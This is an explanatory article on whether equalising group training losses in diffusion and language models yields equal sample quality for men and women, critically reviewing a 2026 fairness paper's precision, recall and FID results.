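# Equal training losses and equal sample quality across groups in generative models

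## Training losses, groups and measures of sample quality

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of real examples and produces new ones. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step, and language models write text one piece at a time. Engineers train both kinds by choosing a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on real data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the loss stops falling.

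People judge a finished model by its outputs, such as faces, biographies or spoken sentences. Engineers optimise the training loss as a surrogate for the quality of these outputs, which is hard to optimise directly. The two usually improve together, and people rarely worry about the difference.

The difference between training loss and sample quality matters for fairness. Suppose a model has a higher loss on women's faces than on men's. Changing the training until the two losses agree would not necessarily make the model generate women's and men's faces equally well, or with equal variety.

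### Two training losses

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, put several kinds of diffusion model into one notation. Training starts with a real image *y*. The program draws a noise level σ at random and adds to every pixel some random noise with standard deviation σ; call this noise *n*. The network *D* receives the noisy image and the value of σ, and predicts the clean image. The program squares the error at each pixel, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by a weight λ(σ), which depends only on the noise level. The training loss is the average over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

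$$L_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\,y,\,n}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\,\lVert D(y+n;\sigma)-y\rVert^2\right]$$

At very high noise, almost nothing of the image remains, and the best estimate of the clean image is close to the average of the whole dataset. At very low noise, there is almost nothing left to remove. Karras and colleagues found that training can reduce the loss substantially only at the levels in between. Even a perfect denoiser would make errors, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The lowest attainable loss is therefore above zero, and it can differ between groups.

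To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats at a lower noise level until no noise remains. This procedure and its settings, such as the number of steps, make up the sampler. Engineers can replace the sampler without retraining the network, and doing so can have a large effect on image quality. Karras and colleagues used a better sampler to improve the FID of an existing network for small ImageNet pictures from 2.07 to 1.55, with no change in its training loss (FID is an image score, explained below, for which lower is better).

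Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a text of *T* tokens:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *q* is the model's probability and θ is its parameters. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1, which is not possible for ordinary text because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

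In both formulas, real data supply both the input and the right answer. The network removes noise from a real photograph or continues a real passage. During generation, the input is the network's own earlier output, so a mistake at one step affects the next, which neither loss measures.

### Group losses and three ways to balance them

The group loss *L*ₐ is the average training loss over the real data of one group *a*, such as photographs of women. The loss gap is the difference between the losses of two groups.

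Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the data, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If three quarters of the examples describe men and the rest describe women, cutting the men's loss by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.0075, while the same cut for women lowers it by only 0.0025. When a network has limited capacity, fitting the larger group better can therefore reduce the average more, although the smaller group may still end up with the lower loss if its data are easier to predict.

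Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, compare three alternatives on image and text models. Reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a fixed factor, here the group's target share divided by its share of the training data. With data split 75 to 25 and a target of 50 to 50, the factors are 2/3 for the larger group and 2 for the smaller, so each group carries half the total weight. Even with equal weights, one group's loss can stay higher if its data are harder to predict.

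Min-max training goes for the gap more directly, by minimising the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_a\ L_a(\theta)$$

At each step, the program computes each group's loss on a small batch of data and updates the network only on the group with the highest loss. When that group's loss drops below another's, the program switches to the other group. The losses tend to converge if every group can reach the same loss. Researchers also call this method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

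Small batches make the choice of group erratic, so Vérine and colleagues use a running average of each group's loss. In their image experiments, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest batch loss. A group with an average of 2.0 moves only to 2.1 after a batch with a loss of 3.0. For diffusion models, they keep a separate average at each noise level, because the group with the higher loss at one level may have the lower loss at another.

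Conditional training gives the network the group label as an extra input, so the denoiser becomes *D*(*y* + *n*; σ, *a*). For a language model, the label can go into the prompt, for example as a request for a biography of a woman. This method does not push the groups' losses towards each other, but it helps because the network no longer has to infer the group from a heavily blurred picture or the first few words of a text. It also lets the user choose the group at generation time.

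### Precision, recall and FID

Evaluators compute a training loss on real data, but they need the model's own samples to compute precision, recall and FID. To compare groups, they generate many samples, sort them by group and measure each group against real data from the same group. A generated face has no group label, so they need a classifier to sort the samples, and the classifier's mistakes affect the group scores.

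All of these metrics compare images by their features, not pixel by pixel. The features are a list of numbers that a pretrained recognition network computes for each image, and similar images get similar numbers. Comparing text requires an equivalent network for passages.

Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated samples that fall within the range of the real data. Recall measures diversity as the share of real data that falls within the range of the generated samples. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) gave a widely used definition of "range" in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They draw a sphere in feature space around every real image, just reaching its *k*th nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres represent the range of the real data, and precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of them.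 For recall, they draw the spheres around the generated images and count the real ones inside. They used *k* = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind.

A toy case with one feature, four images of each kind and *k* = 1 is small enough to do by hand:

| Group | Real images | Generated images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 9, 11, 13, 17 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| B | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 21.0, 21.1, 21.2, 21.3 | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |

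The real images of group A lie one unit apart, so their spheres (intervals, in one dimension) cover everything from 10 to 15. Two of the four generated images fall inside, so precision is 50%. The generated images lie further apart, so their intervals are wider and contain all four real images, and recall is 100%. In group B every generated image is realistic, so precision is 100%, but the generated images are nearly identical. Their intervals reach only from 20.9 to 21.4 and contain one of the four real images, so recall is 25%. If an evaluator pools the groups, precision is 75% and recall is 62.5%, which match neither group's figures.

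FID, the Fréchet inception distance, comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It takes features from an image classifier named Inception and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real images (*r*) with those of the generated images (*g*):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_g + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_r - 2\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r}$$

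With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Even in this simple case, FID can differ greatly between groups that lose the same proportion of their diversity. Suppose the real images of one group have a standard deviation of 1 and those of another have a standard deviation of 4, and the generator gets both means right but halves both standard deviations. FID is then 0.25 for the more uniform group and 4 for the more varied one, which is sixteen times as high.

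Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, meaning that its pictures missed most of the real variety. Yet the FID for both classes was quite good, which they attributed to the low variation within those classes. An FID gap between two groups of people could likewise partly reflect how varied the real photographs of each group are.

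FID also combines fidelity and diversity into one number, so a low value may reflect high precision, high recall or something in between. It can even get worse when individual images improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images scored better individually on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but their FID against the COCO collection of photographs got worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along one direction in feature space, which they link to simple compositions. With more steps, the generated images had shifted towards single objects on uncluttered backgrounds, while COCO contains many busy scenes.

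Precision and recall also have problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on simple artificial cases, such as a generator that drops nine of ten clusters or data with a single outlier. Every metric failed many of the tests. They left out a topology-based pair because a single evaluation on 1,000 points had not finished after half an hour. Vérine and colleagues rely mainly on a topological version of precision and recall, which discards structures in the data that are not statistically significant. This version may well be steadier, but those tests provide no evidence either way.

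The results of these tests can vary with the random seed. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reran the tests to add two new metrics, and seven of the original results came out differently under other seeds. A gap of a point or two between groups may be due more to the metric than to the model.

### How often and how well

Most earlier work on fairness in generative models concerns how often each group appears. *A Fair Generative Model Using LeCam Divergence*, for example, addresses the problem that unbalanced training data lead to very unequal numbers of samples per group. In *Fairness in Generative Modelling*, Vérine (2025) collects several formulas from this literature, all of which are functions of group shares. One measures the distance between the target and generated shares, and another measures how far the generated shares are from an even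 split.

Vérine and colleagues name two such standards. Under "equalized generative odds" every group appears equally often among the samples, and under "matching generative odds" each group has the same share as in the real data. FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, is 44% male and 56% female, so a model meets the matching standard if it generates faces in that ratio and the equalized standard if it generates equal numbers of each. Either standard is easy to meet by generating extra faces and using a classifier to discard the surplus, but this does not improve the quality of the faces that remain.

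The paper's own standard, equalized generative treatment, is that the model should generate every group about equally well. Specifically, a divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one, must be nearly the same for every group.

They use a one-dimensional example to show that group proportions reveal little about how well a model fits each group. Two groups each make up half of the real data and half of the samples, so both proportion standards hold exactly. The overall divergence is 1, where the maximum of 2 means that the distributions do not overlap. In one version of the model, the two groups have almost identical divergences, each close to 1. In another, one group has a divergence of 0.02 and the other 1.98.

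When the proportions match, the overall divergence is the weighted average of the group divergences, which here is (0.02 + 1.98)/2 = 1. To prove their theorem, Vérine and colleagues take two groups of equal size, then raise one group's divergence and lower the other's by the same amount, which leaves the average and the proportions unchanged. The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that training tends to find them.

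A demonstration on faces makes the same point with precision and recall. Vérine and colleagues generated small FFHQ-style faces with one pretrained diffusion model, filtered them so that the shares of men and women matched the target, and then damaged them in two different ways. For the first set they added mild noise to all the faces and duplicated 20% of the images in each group, flipping some of the copies left to right. For the second set they added strong noise to the men's faces only and duplicated only men's faces. The scores, in percent, were:

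| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall precision | 79.06 | 77.12 |
| Overall recall | 60.02 | 60.31 |
| Male precision | 73.96 | 66.53 |
| Female precision | 71.88 | 95.85 |
| Male recall | 47.96 | 1.52 |
| Female recall | 45.01 | 91.22 |

The sets have nearly the same overall scores. In the second set, however, male recall is only 1.52, which means that almost none of the real men's faces lie within the range of the generated ones, while the generated women's faces cover more than nine tenths of the real women's faces. The overall scores are not averages of the group scores, since overall recall in the first set is higher than recall for either group. One likely reason is that a pooled calculation can count a real man's face as covered because a generated woman's face lies close to it.

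The damage was deliberate and came after generation, so the demonstration is not evidence that trained models treat men this badly. It does show that metrics can differ while losses stay the same. One network generated all the faces, and its two losses, one on real photographs of men and one on real photographs of women, are each the same for both sets. In an ordinary model, any difference in quality would have to come from the network or the sampler, and a balanced loss might prevent it. The question is then whether equal group losses guarantee equal group metrics.

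## Face generators trained by three loss-balancing methods

In a 2026 ICML paper, Vérine and colleagues applied reweighting, min-max training and conditional training to each of two public face generators and compared the losses and sample scores for men and women. In one generator, conditional training almost removed the loss gap, but the recall gap grew from 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

Both generators come from Karras and colleagues, were trained on FFHQ, and produce faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They are called VP and VE after two older methods of adding noise. The "variance preserving" method shrinks the pixel values as it adds noise, so their overall spread stays about the same, while the "variance exploding" method just adds more and more noise. The two networks have similar designs but differ in their noise schedules and in how they represent the estimated clean image. Neither receives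 a group label.

### Equalized generative treatment

The formal definition of this standard includes a tolerance, δ, for the difference between groups. Write *P*ₐ for the distribution of real images of group *a*, and *Q*ₐ for the distribution of the model's images of that group. A model meets the standard with tolerance δ if, for every pair of groups *a* and *b*,

$$\left|\,D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)-D_f(P_b\,\|\,Q_b)\,\right|\le\delta$$

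The symbol *D* with a subscript *f* stands for an f-divergence. To compute one, take the probability density *p*(*x*) of an image in the real data, divide it by its density *q*(*x*) under the model, apply a function *f* to the ratio, and average over the model's images:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\int f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)q(x)\,dx$$

Another term covers real images that the model never generates. The function *f* is convex and equals zero at 1, so a perfect model has a divergence of zero. Different choices of *f* give different divergences. For example, *f*(*t*) = |*t* − 1| gives the total absolute difference between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2.

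Suppose half of the real men in a dataset have beards but only 20% of the generated men do, and nothing else differs. The divergence for men is |0.5 − 0.2| + |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.6. If 20% of the real women wear glasses and 10% of the generated women do, the divergence for women is 0.2. The gap is 0.4, so this model meets the standard at a tolerance of 0.4 but not at 0.1.

The standard restricts only the difference in quality between groups. A model with a divergence of 1.5 for both men and women meets it perfectly, although it generates poor images of both. Anyone applying the standard therefore has to check the level of quality as well as the gap.

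### What equality costs

Vérine and colleagues prove a lower limit on the overall error of any model that treats groups equally. Consider all the models that a given kind of network could become. For each group, take the version that fits that group best, and combine these versions into one ideal model *Q*\*. If a real model *Q* generates the groups in the right proportions and meets the standard with tolerance δ, then

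$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ \max_a D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q^*_a)-\delta$$

In other words, the overall divergence can be at most δ lower than the best attainable divergence for the hardest group.

The proof starts from the fact that no model of this kind can have a lower divergence on the hardest group than the ideal model does. Under equal treatment, no other group's divergence can be more than δ below the hardest group's. When the proportions match, the overall divergence is a weighted average of the group divergences, so it also cannot be more than δ below the hardest group's.

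If two groups of equal size have best attainable divergences of 0.2 and 0.6, a network that reached both would have an overall divergence of 0.4. If the two divergences must be exactly equal, the overall divergence is at least 0.6, and the easier group's divergence is at least three times its best attainable value. Allowing the two to differ by up to 0.1 lets the easier group's divergence fall to 0.5 and the overall divergence to 0.55.

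This trade-off applies only to a network already close to its best. If the two divergences start at 0.8 and 1.0, further training could lower both to 0.6, which would make them equal and improve the results for both groups.

The most direct way to enforce the standard would be to add a penalty for the gap, with a factor *k* for its strength:

$$\min_Q\ D_f(P\,\|\,Q)+k\sum_{a,b}\left|\,D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)-D_f(P_b\,\|\,Q_b)\,\right|$$

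Vérine and colleagues reject this as impractical. Closing a gap can mean lowering one group's divergence or raising another's, and each known training method can only do one of these. For example, minimizing an upper bound on a divergence helps lower the divergence, but raising the bound does not ensure that the divergence rises. They therefore use min-max training, which only requires lowering the worst group's divergence.

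Min-max training does not always produce equality. In the example with best values of 0.2 and 0.6, a network that reached both would already have the lowest possible maximum. Raising the 0.2 would not reduce that maximum, so a gap of 0.4 would remain. The method closes the gap only when improving one group makes the other worse.

In a lay summary of the paper, Vérine and colleagues describe min-max training as concentrating on the group with the worst generation quality at the time. The program instead picks the group with the highest denoising loss and never measures generation quality during training. The theorem does not connect a gap in denoising losses to a gap in divergences, so whether balancing the losses also balances the divergences has to be tested empirically.

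### Choosing the worst group at each noise level

The algorithm for diffusion models runs as follows:

1. Before training, the program sets up a running average for every combination of group and noise level, starting at zero.
2. It draws a small batch of labelled faces and a noise level for each, and adds the noise.
3. It computes the current squared error for each combination of group and noise level.
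4. It updates each running average with the current error.
5. At each noise level, it picks the group with the highest running average.
6. It adds up the current errors of the picked groups, adjusts the network to reduce the sum, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose there are two noise levels. At low noise, the running average error is 0.20 for men and 0.23 for women, and at high noise it is 0.60 for men and 0.55 for women. The program therefore trains on women's faces at low noise and on men's at high noise. If it chose one group for all noise levels, it would compare totals of 0.80 and 0.78, train only on men's faces, and do nothing about the higher error for women at low noise. Vérine and colleagues choose a group separately at each level because errors at some levels can reduce the fidelity of the finished images and errors at others can reduce their diversity.

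The algorithm uses a fixed list of noise levels, but the usual training method for these networks draws them from a continuous range. According to the appendix to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025), the logarithm of the noise level σ follows a normal distribution, typically with a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The median σ is then about 0.3, and roughly two thirds of the draws lie between 0.09 and 1. Because values rarely repeat, a program has to sort them into intervals, but the published algorithm does not specify how many. Narrow intervals make each running average noisy because it includes few faces, while wide intervals can hide a change in which group has the higher loss.

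The published steps also omit the weight λ(σ) that normally multiplies the error at each noise level. This may only be a simplification in the write-up. If the code omitted it too, min-max training would have changed the balance between noise levels as well as between groups, and either change could explain its effect on the images.

Reweighting is a much milder change. With a target of equal shares on FFHQ, it multiplies the loss by 0.50/0.44, or about 1.14, for men and by 0.50/0.56, or about 0.89, for women. These factors depend only on the size of each group, so the method gives more weight to men's faces even if women's have the higher loss. If the target is FFHQ's own proportions, both factors are 1 and training is unchanged. Vérine and colleagues apply the rescaling separately at each noise level. Conditional training keeps the usual loss and requires slightly more parameters.

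### Loss gaps and quality gaps

The original VP network has different losses for men and women across the range of noise levels. All three methods reduce this gap substantially, and conditional training almost eliminates it. The original VE network already has fairly balanced losses.

The differences in loss are small. Vérine and colleagues average the losses over noise levels and set the lower group's loss to 1.00. On this scale, some of their values for women fall between 1.03 and 1.05. Because these are ratios, they do not show whether a method closed a gap by lowering the higher loss or by raising the lower one.

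To score the samples, they used 20,000 generated faces per group and as many real ones. DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they had trained further on FFHQ, supplied the features and also sorted the generated faces into men and women. They calculated topological precision and recall ten times, each time with a different random compression of the features, and averaged the results. The table gives the scores for the VP network when the generated faces have the same proportions of men and women as FFHQ. Precision and recall are in percent, with men's score before women's:

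| Training | Precision | Gap | Recall | Gap | FID | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.2 / 97.2 | 2.0 | 91.7 / 87.5 | 4.2 | 3.12 / 2.78 | 0.34 |
| Conditional | 96.8 / 98.4 | 1.6 | 91.5 / 84.7 | 6.8 | 3.41 / 3.32 | 0.08 |
| Reweighted | 94.9 / 96.7 | 1.8 | 92.2 / 89.8 | 2.3 | 3.28 / 2.84 | 0.44 |
| Min-max | 96.8 / 96.7 | 0.1 | 86.6 / 86.4 | 0.2 | 3.51 / 3.27 | 0.24 |

The conditional network has the smallest loss gap but the largest recall gap in the table, so a smaller loss gap did not bring more equal quality overall. Its precision gap shrank slightly. Men's recall hardly changed, while women's fell by 2.8 points, so the generated women's faces covered less of the real variety than before. The min-max network has a larger loss gap than the conditional one, but its precision and recall gaps almost disappeared.

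The methods rank differently by FID gap. Of the four, conditional training has the smallest gap between women and men, and reweighting has the largest. Conditional training made images worse for both groups, as measured by a higher FID. Women's FID was lower to begin with and rose by 0.54, while men's rose by 0.29, so the two ended up close together.

Which group is disadvantaged depends on the metric. In the original network, women have better precision and FID, and men have better recall. Vérine and colleagues base their conclusions about fairness on precision, recall and their sum, and report FID for completeness. Their theorems do not cover FID because it is not an f-divergence. The metrics also have biases, so none of these rankings is conclusive.

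The VE network allows a comparison without any new training. Its losses were fairly balanced, but it had a precision gap of 2.1 points and a recall gap of 4.4, almost the same as the VP network's 2.0 and 4.2. If the loss gap were the main cause of the quality gap, the VE network should have clearly smaller quality gaps. Two networks are a very small sample, and these two differ in other ways, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the loss gap matters much.

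Correlating loss gaps with quality gaps across many networks would be a more systematic check. Vérine and colleagues compared errors in group proportions with quality gaps across all their image and text experiments and found almost no association, but they did not do the same for losses. They conclude from the image results that a loss gap is a useful diagnostic, but that closing it is not sufficient for equal quality.

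### Precision and recall gaps that cancel

Vérine and colleagues nevertheless argue that min-max training is the only one of the three methods that reduces quality gaps systematically. They base this partly on experiments with language models, where the gaps were much larger. For images, their case depends heavily on a combined gap, which they get by adding each group's precision and recall and taking the difference between the sums:

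$$\delta_{PR}=\left|\,(P_{\text{men}}+R_{\text{men}})-(P_{\text{women}}+R_{\text{women}})\,\right|$$

This is the same as adding the two gaps with their signs. If men are ahead on precision and women on recall, the gaps cancel. In an extreme case, a model could generate men with 100% precision and 50% recall, and women with the reverse, and the combined gap would be zero. The men would all look realistic and much alike, while half of the women's faces would be unrealistic.

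Something milder happened with the VE network when Vérine and colleagues filtered its samples to equal numbers of men and women:

| | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VE network | 97.2 / 97.6 | 85.8 / 83.6 | 1.8 |
| After min-max training | 98.1 / 96.1 | 87.8 / 90.1 | 0.3 |

Min-max training reduced the combined gap between men and women from 1.8 to 0.3, but the precision gap grew from 0.4 to 2.0 and the recall gap from 2.2 to 2.3. In the original network, women led on precision and men on recall. After min-max training, men led on precision and women on recall, by similar amounts, so the two gaps nearly cancelled.

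Vérine and colleagues point out that the sum of precision and recall counts as an f-divergence. So by their definition, the min-max network treats the groups more equally for that choice of *f*, but it does not do so for a user who cares about realism and variety separately.

The separate gaps for both networks and both sets of proportions give a fuller picture. Each cell has the precision gap first and the recall gap second, in percentage points:

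| Network and proportions | Original | Conditional | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP, as in FFHQ | 2.0 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 6.8 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| VP, equal | 2.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 7.7 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| VE, as in FFHQ | 2.1 / 4.4 | 0.9 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 1.1 |
| VE, equal | 0.4 / 2.2 | 3.2 / 9.7 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 2.3 |

Min-max training reduced both gaps in three of the four rows, usually by more than the other methods did. Reweighting reduced both gaps in all four, so on these figures it is the more consistent method for images. Min-max training is ahead in every row only on the combined gap.

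The FID results partly support the original claim. Min-max training narrowed the FID gap in all four rows, although in one row only from 0.35 to 0.33. Reweighting widened it in both VP rows. But conditional training narrowed the FID gap more than min-max training did in every row, even though it increased the combined gap in every row. A claim that one method works systematically therefore needs to specify the metric.

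### Equality with lower scores

A small gap is worth less if the method achieves it by making the better-served group worse off. In the VP network with FFHQ's proportions, min-max training narrowed the recall gap by lowering recall for both groups, from 91.7 to 86.6 for men and from 87.5 to 86.4 for women. The precision result was better, because men, who had the lower score, gained 1.6 points while women lost 0.5.

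Adding up precision and recall for each group gives a rough view of who gained and who lost. The highest possible sum is 200, and men's sum again comes first:

| Network and proportions | Original | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP, as in FFHQ | 186.9 / 184.7 | 187.1 / 186.5 | 183.4 / 183.1 |
| VP, equal | 187.3 / 185.0 | 186.9 / 186.3 | 183.4 / 182.8 |
| VE, as in FFHQ | 183.7 / 181.4 | 184.8 / 182.5 | 186.4 / 185.6 |
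| VE, equal | 183.0 / 181.2 | 184.5 / 185.1 | 185.9 / 186.2 |

In the VP network, min-max training left both groups with lower sums than they had at the start. Women already had a sum of 184.7 in the first row, so a model could have reached equality by lowering only the men's sum to that level. Min-max training is meant to improve the worst-off group, but by this measure the worst-off group ended up 1.6 points lower. Reweighting left a combined gap of 0.6, compared with 0.3 under min-max training, but both groups scored more than three points higher. Most people in either group would probably prefer the reweighted network.

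In the VE network, min-max training helped both groups. Under FFHQ's proportions, women's recall rose from 83.4 to 88.4 and men's from 87.8 to 89.5. Vérine and colleagues advise reading the fairness gains as a redistribution of errors from one group to another. These results fit that description poorly, since both groups did worse in one network and better in the other. Oddly, the large gains came in the network whose losses were already fairly balanced.

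In the VP network, every method made FID worse for both groups, under either set of proportions. In the VE network with FFHQ's proportions, min-max training worsened FID from 3.27 to 3.67 for men and from 2.92 to 3.34 for women, even though their precision and recall sums improved.

Overall scores would not have shown any of this. For the VP network with FFHQ's proportions, overall recall rose from 84.3 to 91.2 after min-max training, while recall fell for both men and women. Overall precision fell from 95.2 to 89.4, although both groups had a precision of almost 97. As in the demonstration with damaged faces, a score computed on the pooled groups is not an average of the group scores, so it can move in the opposite direction.

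### Measurement noise and a missing control

Some of these differences may be noise. Comparing results under the two sets of proportions provides a rough check. Filtering changes how many men and women are in the sample but not the kinds of male or female faces the network generates, so each group's scores should stay about the same. The original VP network's gaps are similar, at 2.0 and 4.2 under one set of proportions and 2.2 and 4.5 under the other. But the original VE network's precision gap drops from 2.1 to 0.4, and its recall gap from 4.4 to 2.2. The network and its losses are the same in both cases, so the change must come from the evaluation, such as which faces happened to be in the sample.

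The conditional VE network varies even more. It should need no retraining for new proportions, since the user can request more men or more women, yet its recall gap is 2.7 under FFHQ's proportions and 9.7 under equal ones. Swings this large make the VE results weak evidence for or against any method. They also weaken the comparison between the original VP and VE networks, whose quality gaps look nearly identical only under FFHQ's proportions. The increase in the precision gap from 0.4 to 2.0 under min-max training could be noise too, but the cancelling is a problem with the combined gap either way.

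The VP results are more consistent across the two sets of proportions. In both cases, conditional training gave a larger recall gap than the original network, and min-max training brought both gaps below one point. The main finding, that the method with the most equal losses had the most unequal recall, therefore does not depend on a single evaluation.

The 2.6-point increase in the recall gap with conditional training may depend on a single training run. Vérine and colleagues repeated the random compression of the features ten times, but they report no repeated training runs. Networks trained the same way from different random seeds can differ, so without repeats it is impossible to tell how much of the increase is due to conditional training.

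The experiment also lacks a control network trained further without loss balancing. The original networks are the public versions with no extra training, so the retrained networks differ from them in both training method and amount of training. The overall FID got worse in all twelve comparisons between a retrained network and its original. Since this happened with three quite different methods, the extra training itself may be partly responsible.

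The same may be true of the fairness gains. Reweighting is probably the closest of the three methods to ordinary training, because its basic factors are near 1, yet it reduced the precision and recall gaps in every row. Some of that reduction might have happened without reweighting.

It is unclear how much extra training the networks received. Vérine and colleagues report one million steps of 256 images each in about five hours on eight V100 graphics processors. That is about 14,000 images per second, which is implausibly fast for this hardware, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. A control that continued each public network's ordinary training for the same number of steps, with several random seeds, would show how much of the change in each gap is due to balancing the losses.

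## Language models that write biographies of men and women

Vérine and colleagues also applied the three balancing methods to language models that write short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. The gaps between men and women were much larger than they were for faces. Before balancing, precision was 21 to 25 points higher for women's biographies than for men's. Min-max training narrowed both the precision gap and the recall gap in all four models, but at least two thirds of every gap remained.

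### Fine-tuning and scoring the models

Two of the models are Meta's LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The other two are versions of Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters. One is pretrained, meaning it has only learned to continue text, and the other is instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained it further to follow requests. The real data are the openings of Wikipedia biographies, roughly 75% of which are about men.

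Every model received the same request, to write the summary section of a Wikipedia article about a person of its choice. For conditional training, the request also specified whether the person should be a man or a woman.

Vérine and colleagues did not adjust all of each model's parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to *W*:

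$$W' = W + BA$$

They used a rank of 8, so *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain about 33,000. Training therefore takes little computation (two hours on one processor for the smallest model), but it can change the model only to a limited extent. Vérine and colleagues suggest that the computation required limited the gains for text.

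A program sorts the generated biographies by gender by comparing how often "he", "him" and "his" appear with how often "she", "her" and "hers" do. The more frequent group determines the label, and ties get none. Vérine and colleagues call this rule perfect in the main text and noisy in the appendix. It would mislabel a biography of a woman that mostly describes her father, for example, but such cases are probably rare in short summaries.

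The Qwen3 embedding model then computes the features of each biography, and topological precision and recall are calculated the same way as for faces. Precision here measures resemblance to real biographies, not factual accuracy. One published sample from the 1B model describes a Roman general who was assassinated in 44 BC and went into exile in Corsica in 41 BC.

### Precision and recall gaps

Each cell shows the precision gap first and the recall gap second, in percentage points:

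| Model | Baseline | Conditional | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 21.18 / 11.46 | 19.09 / 7.81 | 21.29 / 9.22 | 19.55 / 7.73 |
| LLaMA 3B | 25.37 / 15.06 | 24.31 / 12.26 | 22.88 / 12.29 | 22.27 / 12.87 |
| Gemma 4B, pretrained | 20.90 / 12.13 | 23.17 / 11.08 | 19.67 / 11.71 | 19.13 / 11.67 |
| Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 22.30 / 6.50 | 24.16 / 8.41 | 20.91 / 6.20 | 21.65 / 6.28 |

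The generated biographies of women have higher precision but lower recall than those of men in every configuration. In the LLaMA 3B baseline, precision is 78.43 for women and 53.06 for men, while recall is 72.34 for women and 87.40 for men. Nearly half of that model's biographies of men therefore fall outside the range of real ones. Its biographies of women are more realistic but cover less of the variety in real biographies of women.

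Min-max training narrowed the gaps partly by making results worse for the group that was ahead. In LLaMA 3B, men's precision rose by 1.7 points and women's fell by 1.4. Women's recall rose by 0.6 points and men's fell by 1.6, so about three quarters of the reduction in the recall gap came from men doing worse. LLaMA 1B did better on recall, which rose by 3.8 points for women and did not fall for men. But its precision fell for both groups, and the precision gap narrowed only because women's fell more.

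Conditional training narrowed both gaps in the LLaMA models but widened the precision gap in both versions of Gemma. In pretrained Gemma, women's precision rose from 87.12 to 88.64, while men's fell from 66.22 to 65.46.

Reweighting did about as well as min-max training. It narrowed seven of the eight gaps, and the eighth grew by only 0.11 points. In instruction-tuned Gemma, it left both gaps slightly smaller than min-max training did. Vérine and colleagues report no repeated training runs for text either, so differences of a point between methods may be due to chance.

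### Two definitions of the combined gap

Vérine and colleagues also report a combined gap for text, but they calculate it differently. For faces, it was the difference between the groups' sums of precision and recall. For biographies, they add the two gaps:

$$\delta_{\text{text}}=|P_{\text{men}}-P_{\text{women}}|+|R_{\text{men}}-R_{\text{women}}|$$

Because women lead on precision and men on recall, the two gaps partly cancel under the image definition but not under this one. Recomputing the combined gap from the group scores gives:

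| Model | Text definition, baseline → min-max | Image definition, baseline → min-max |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 32.65 → 27.28 | 9.72 → 11.83 |
| LLaMA 3B | 40.43 → 35.13 | 10.31 → 9.40 |
| Gemma 4B, pretrained | 33.03 → 30.79 | 8.77 → 7.47 |
| Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 28.81 → 27.93 | 15.80 → 15.36 |

Min-max training made LLaMA 1B less fair by the image definition, as did the other two methods. The recall gap shrank by 3.7 points and the precision gap by only 1.6, so men's lead in recall offset less of women's lead in precision. Few people would call that a step backwards, since both gaps got smaller.

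The reverse happens with faces. In the VE network trained on equal numbers of men and women, min-max training shrank the combined gap under the image definition but raised it from 2.6 to 4.3 under the text definition.

Each of the two published tables uses the definition under which min-max training narrows the combined gap in every row. This may well be an oversight, and min-max training still narrows seven of the eight combined gaps whichever definition is applied to both tables. But under the definition in the paper's text, reweighting narrows all eight, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that only min-max training works systematically.

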